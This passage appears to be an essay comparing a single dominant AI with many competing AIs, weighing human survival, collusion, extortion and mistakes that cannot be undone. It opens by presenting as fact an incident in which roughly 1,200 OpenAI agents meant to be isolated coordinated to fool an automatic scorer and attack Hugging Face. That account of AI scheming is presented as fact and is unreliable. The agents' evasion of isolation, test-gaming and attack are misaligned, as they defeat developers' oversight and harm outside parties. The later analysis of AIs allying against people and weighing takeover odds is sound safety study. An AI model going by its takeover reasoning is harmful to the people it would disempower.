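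OpenAI was testing agents' ability to exploit software flaws and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and formed large teams, and 700 worked together on the attack on Hugging Face. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she had expected to find a few separate escapes, or one agent with several helpers.

According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, one agent set up the organisation's main board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. Over the following days the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, nearly 60 per agent. They shared tools and research, asked each other for help and broke large problems into smaller tasks.

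One agent became an important coordinator. It issued hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. The investigators looked closely at 30 agents and found that nine had received work traceable to the coordinator. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%. The hierarchy was loose, since this agent had a lot of influence but most assignments came from others.

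The agents had first come together to cheat on their test. Many believed their tasks were impossible, so they looked for ways to make the automatic scorer accept a false solution. According to Greenblatt, within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days on joint projects to get it past the scorer. At least one agent declined to take part in the attack because it considered the activity malicious.

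The incident is strong evidence that similar agents can organise quickly on a large scale, without a plan from above and against their developer's wishes. It supports Wei Dai's point that AIs with the same aim could avoid many of the difficulties people have in working together. It also suggests that counting agents can mislead, because 1,200 of them acted in some respects like one large organisation, and to the people affected they were colluding.

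The sharing of cheats on the board is much weaker evidence about how agents with different values would behave. These agents came from one company and were taking the same kind of test, so they had little reason to fight each other. Cheats are also easy to share, because an agent that passes one on can still use it. An agent that gives up land, chips or energy loses the use of them, and nothing on the board required the agents to decide who would get such resources.

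## Which outcome is better, and for whom

Powerful AIs would have to settle who gets land, chips and energy, and people need some of these too. A comparison of the three outcomes has to cover at least four things: whether people survive and keep any influence, how much of what they value is achieved, how much waste and harm conflict causes, and whether anyone can undo a mistake.

| | Singleton | Multipolar under rules | Stable conflict |
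|---|---|---|---|
| Human survival and influence | Depends on one set of values | Depends on whether some AIs protect people and the rest let them | People may die as bystanders |
| Value achieved | Perhaps nearly all or nearly nothing | Probably a share | A share, minus the cost of fighting |
| Waste and suffering from conflict | Little once it is in power | Low while the rules hold | High, and possibly extreme |
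| Undoing mistakes | Only if the singleton allows it | Possible, though a treaty may be hard to change | Hard, because nobody gains by stopping alone |

People and AIs may rank these outcomes differently. A risk-neutral AI would value a 5% chance of owning everything roughly as much as a guaranteed 5% share. People who expect to die in most of the cases where they lose would much prefer the guaranteed share.

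### Safety in numbers

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many AIs to one. In their opening thought experiment, each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates.

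With 20 AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

This assumes that the chances are independent. If all 20 AIs share one flaw in their training, either all of them are aligned or none is, and the chance that at least one is aligned stays at 10%. Twenty AIs from four developers might be closer to four independent attempts than to twenty, and four attempts would give about 34%.

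The expected share of aligned AIs is 10% in all these cases. So someone who thinks a tenth of the future is a tenth as good as all of it has no reason to prefer 20 AIs to one. The argument works only if a small aligned share is worth proportionally more than a large one.

A multipolar outcome might be better for most people than a singleton, because keeping people alive takes few resources compared with what a powerful AI could own. One aligned AI with a twentieth of the world's resources could presumably feed and house everyone, and most people would care much more about that than about who gets distant galaxies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that people could have influence even if most AIs are misaligned, as small states do when they join a coalition.

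But a few aligned AIs might be too weak to protect anyone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of AIs is aligned, and the result is very sensitive to how large that mass has to be:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of 20 | Chance of having that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | 32% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 4% |

People do slightly better with 20 AIs than with one if four aligned AIs are enough for a good outcome, but worse if five are needed. A larger population makes the result more certain. With a thousand AIs, each with an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10%. That is good for people if 5% is enough and disastrous if 20% is needed.

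Survival may also depend on the most dangerous AI, whatever the best one does. Suppose 18 of the 20 AIs are misaligned, and each has a 5% chance of releasing something that kills everyone. The chance that at least one does so is about 60%, unless the two aligned AIs can prevent it.

The 10% figure may also differ between the two worlds. The AI that wins a fight for supremacy could be more ruthless than average, which would make a singleton less likely to be aligned than a randomly chosen AI. But a developer with a long lead might have time to be careful, while 20 developers in a close race might all rush. If the careful developer has a 50% chance of success and each of the racing developers has 10%, the single AI looks much better.

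Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call their judgement tentative. They say that readers who think one AI would be safer should reverse every recommendation in the draft.

### Whether AIs would unite against people

Some people hope to control misaligned AIs by setting them against one another. AIs that don't share human values probably don't share each other's values either, so people might reward each AI for exposing the others.

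Thane Ruthenis disagrees, arguing in an Alignment Forum essay that mutually misaligned AIs would ally against humans. AIs with opposed goals can still have a common interest in removing anyone who could switch them off or build new rivals. They can agree to exclude humans from the bargaining even if they disagree about what to do with the world. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly expects superintelligences to form a balance of power that excludes humans.

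If two AIs are equally strong, people may be able to give one an advantage over the other, so both AIs have a reason to treat people well. But the AIs could also stay equal by dividing up what people own, as A and C could do with B's units in the earlier coalition example. People keep their influence only until the AIs agree to this, and AIs that are good at making binding agreements could probably do so quickly.

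A possible reply is that AIs with partly human values would unite more naturally, because protecting people gives them an obvious common cause, while misaligned AIs with random goals would have to invent one. The misaligned AIs might then form a coalition in response, leaving two camps, and people would again depend on whether the AIs on their side had a critical mass.

Each member of a large alliance also gains less. If taking everything from people is worth 100 units to an AI acting alone, it is worth only 5 to each of 20 equal partners. An AI that already gets 8 units from trading with people would refuse to join, even if the plan were certain to succeed.

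Secrecy also gets harder as the number of plotters grows. If each of 20 plotters has an independent 10% chance of warning people, the chance that at least one does is 88%. The calculation again wouldn't hold for copies of one model, because they might all stay silent for the same reason. A warning only helps if it comes while people can still act on it.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the EA Forum, questions whether powerful AIs would subjugate or eradicate people. It uses evolutionary biology and game theory to examine the other stable outcomes that groups of mutually powerful agents tend to reach. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that the strong always destroy the weak. But because every agent in these groups has power, the argument is more encouraging about how AIs would treat each other than about how they would treat people who had lost their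 power.

### Slightly wrong values

An AI could also be nearly aligned, rather than simply aligned or not. Yudkowsky has argued that a future shaped by values even slightly different from human ones could be worth almost nothing to people. This idea is called value fragility. Two sets of values can recommend much the same actions in ordinary life but very different ones when an agent is able to rearrange everything. For example, an AI that cares about pleasure and one that cares about satisfied wishes would both cure diseases. But if each controlled a galaxy, the first might fill it with identical blissful minds and the second with minds whose wishes are very easy to satisfy.

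Many people have the intuition that several centres of power would be less dangerous than one, even if none of the AIs had exactly the right values, but it is surprisingly hard to say why.

Some may hope that at least one of many AIs will have the right values. This is again the argument from numbers, and it gets weaker the more closely an AI's values must match human values. If the match must be exact, each AI might have a one in a thousand chance of achieving it, and 20 AIs would have only a 2% chance of including one that does.

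Rivals mainly limit how much an AI controls, so competition might not stop it from pursuing its values to an extreme. An AI with a hundredth of the galaxies could optimise that hundredth as thoroughly as a singleton would optimise all of them. If the AIs merged, the resulting system would pursue a compromise between their values, which might include nothing that people want.

The most promising version of this argument concerns how the AIs would live together. Suppose a good life needs ten things, and a life that lacks any one of them is worth very little. Each of ten AIs understands nine of these things but misses a different one, such as freedom or friendship. If they divide up the universe and each arranges its own region, life in every region will be worth very little. But if they shape the same societies together, or if people can move between regions, one AI may supply what another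 leaves out.

Having several powerful AIs instead of one helps most when they have to share a world and least when they can retreat to separate territories. Unfortunately, separate territories are also one of the simplest ways to keep the peace.

Value fragility may also be false, or true only in extreme cases. An AI that tries to be helpful and honest but has a slightly odd idea of honesty is much closer to what people want than one that wants to fill space with a single product. Or an AI may get nearly everything it wants from a few resources and have little interest in the rest. Either possibility would make both a singleton and a multipolar world less frightening.

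If value fragility is true, an AI whose values differ slightly from human values may also think that a future run by humans is worth almost nothing. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to it, a failed one 0, and human rule 2. It would attempt a takeover with any chance of success above 2%. If people could credibly promise it a share worth 20, it would need a chance above 20%. People who expect to live alongside imperfectly aligned AIs may therefore gain a lot from being able to keep a promise to share power.

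### Bystanders and hostages

Even perfectly aligned AIs could harm people by fighting each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that in the Cuban Missile Crisis, each side would probably have preferred complete surrender to total nuclear war, yet they came close to starting one.

One objection is that AIs could fight a limited war and then go back to negotiating. The centre replies that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could make later bargaining impossible.

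The danger of war lasts as long as the rivalry does, while the fight to become a singleton happens once. If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, a singleton carries a 90% risk of disaster at the start. A multipolar world with a 1% chance each year of a war that kills everyone reaches the same total risk after about 229 years. At 0.1% a year, it takes about 2,300 years.

These totals make the plural world look worse than it is, since many generations would have lived in the meantime and might have found ways to make war less likely. But if the risk never falls, the total keeps rising. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that a high enough risk of persistent conflict could make it safer to gamble once on a singleton.

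According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the worst bargaining failures could be worse than human extinction. Extinction would prevent all future suffering as well as all future happiness, but in a conflict, an agent could keep people or other minds alive in order to hurt them.

If one AI, A, cares about people and another, B, doesn't, B can extort resources from A by threatening to harm people. The threat works only because A cares, so an AI that protects people can also make them useful as hostages. If computer programs can suffer, B wouldn't need to capture anyone, because it could threaten to create a billion minds in pain, which might use little of its hardware.

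B would rather get its way without carrying out the threat. But A may have committed never to give in, or may think B is bluffing, while B has committed to following through. The same failures that start wars could then cause deliberate harm on a larger scale than any ordinary war would.

The argument holds even if such a future is unlikely. Someone who thinks it would be a thousand times as bad as extinction should be as worried by a 0.1% chance of it as by certain extinction.

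A sceptic can answer this in several ways. Carrying out a failed threat uses resources and gains nothing directly, so a sensible B would do it only to protect its reputation or because it had committed itself to doing so. If A reliably ignores threats, B has little reason to make them. AIs could also adopt surrogate goals, so that B threatens something worthless instead of people. Nobody knows whether programs can suffer. Many people would also reject the claim that any amount of suffering is a thousand times as bad as losing the whole human future.

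These are good reasons to think that large-scale extortion is unlikely. They are less reassuring for the early period, when AIs may lack reliable ways to commit themselves or check each other's commitments. A's refusal to give in deters B only if B learns of it before making its own commitment.

On this count a singleton has an advantage, because it has no rival to extort. But it could still cause enormous suffering through cruelty or indifference, and nobody could stop it.

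### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Bostrom finds a good singleton attractive mainly because it could solve coordination problems. It could end arms races and the race to colonise space, and it could change what competition rewards so that evolution no longer pushes the population in a bad direction.

He also thinks a singleton might prevent extreme inequality. If one state or small group gained a decisive advantage, it could take almost everything for itself and perhaps become a singleton on its own terms. A singleton already in place could divide the benefits more fairly. This argument supports a singleton that people set up on agreed terms much more than one that an AI creates by gaining such an advantage.

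A drawback of a singleton is that if it goes wrong, the whole civilisation goes wrong with it. Bostrom lists several ways a world of many states limits the damage one bad state can do. More successful states can overtake it or invade it. Its people can leave. Inventions from abroad can reach it, and the example of better societies can inspire reform. None of these would work against a bad singleton, because there would be no society outside it.

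Variety inside a singleton would help with mistakes in how particular societies are run, but less with mistakes in the singleton's own values. To fix those, the singleton would have to let its inhabitants change its values, and an AI confident in them might see no reason to.

Mistakes can also become permanent in a multipolar world. Suppose ten AIs sign a treaty that can be changed only if all ten agree, and each has an independent 80% chance of approving a needed correction. The correction would pass only about 11% of the time. Majority voting would make changes easier, but a powerful AI may refuse to join a treaty that its rivals could rewrite. Stable conflict is hard to leave for a similar reason. Selection in a multipolar world could also eliminate values that no later agreement would restore.

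A plural world can become a singleton later if its members decide they need one, but a singleton that wants to stay in power can prevent a plural world from emerging. People who are unsure which outcome is better therefore have a reason to delay a singleton, as long as the plural world is safe enough to wait in.

Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force could do great harm if other powers are strong enough to resist, and that trying to prevent one could also be harmful and risky in some cases. A bad singleton might also waste a lot on bureaucracy, although he doesn't think every singleton would resemble a large human bureaucracy.

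### One armed power or several

Much of the case for a singleton rests on the old idea that peace requires a single power with a monopoly on force. The political scientists Abramson, Awad and Kenkel tested that idea with a mathematical model in *Designing Political Order* (World Politics, 2025). They found that whenever a monopoly of force can keep the peace, an order in which several agents stay armed can do so too, generally with less spending on weapons.

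A small example, much simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Two AIs, A and B, have 100 units between them. War destroys 36 units and leaves the winner with the other 64. Each weapon uses up one unit, and an AI's chance of winning equals its share of all the weapons. An AI that plans an attack can secretly change how many weapons it has.

Suppose each AI has 1 weapon and they split the rest, so each keeps 49 units. An attacker does best with 7 weapons, which give it a 7/8 chance of winning 64 units. That is worth 56 units on average, or 49 after subtracting the 7 units used for weapons. This is the same as each AI gets without attacking, so 1 weapon each is enough to keep the peace.

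If only A is armed, it could rob B with hardly any weapons and end up with 64 units. A peaceful order therefore has to leave A with at least 64 units, not counting what it puts into weapons. This leaves B with so little that it is tempted to arm in secret and rebel, and A needs about 6.7 weapons to deter B.

| | Both armed | Only A armed, with just enough weapons | Only A armed, with as many as A prefers |
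|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons in total | 2 | 6.7 | 16 |
| A keeps | 49 | 64 | 68 |
| B keeps | 49 | 29 | 16 |

If war destroyed only 20 units, two armed AIs could keep the peace with 5 weapons each, but no monopoly could.

Abramson and colleagues explain that inefficient monopolies may persist because an agent gains most as a monopolist that spends more on coercion than peace requires. The last column illustrates this, since extra weapons let A take more from B. A leading AI might therefore prefer to be a singleton even if shared power would waste less.

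The Anarchist Library's *Anarchy is Mathematically Superior to Statism in Providing Peace*, a summary by a reader who welcomes the result, gives some of the conditions. The advantage of shared force is greatest when the agents are about equally strong. It shrinks as one agent pulls ahead, and a monopoly may be the most efficient arrangement if that agent's lead is large enough. Economies of scale in fighting aren't enough to make a monopoly efficient if the agents start out equal. When agents don't know each other's strength, making peace certain can take so many weapons that everyone is better off accepting some risk of war.

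The summary endorses the conclusion but criticizes the model for assuming agents far more rational than real people. That objection is weaker for powerful AIs, which may be closer to the calculating agents of game theory. The assumption that the agents are similarly strong is a bigger problem, since it might hold among mature AIs but is doubtful during rapid growth.

The result also concerns which peaceful orders are possible, and armed agents may fail to reach one. *What Kind of Order Out of Anarchy?* is much gloomier about a world where people get protection either from self-governing groups or from rulers who provide it for profit. Self-government is best for the population but has trouble surviving. Usually, competing lords end up in control, and their rivalry uses up everything that collective protection saves. The population can end up as badly off as it would be with no state, or worse.

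In a world of powerful AIs, people could be in that population's position, with armed AIs competing over them. In the example above, B keeps something under A's monopoly only because it could arm itself and rebel. If each of B's weapons were worth only a sixteenth of one of A's, A could deter any rebellion with 4 weapons and keep the other 96 units. Sharing force may benefit whoever has a share, but people without a share would have to rely on the values of the AIs that have one.
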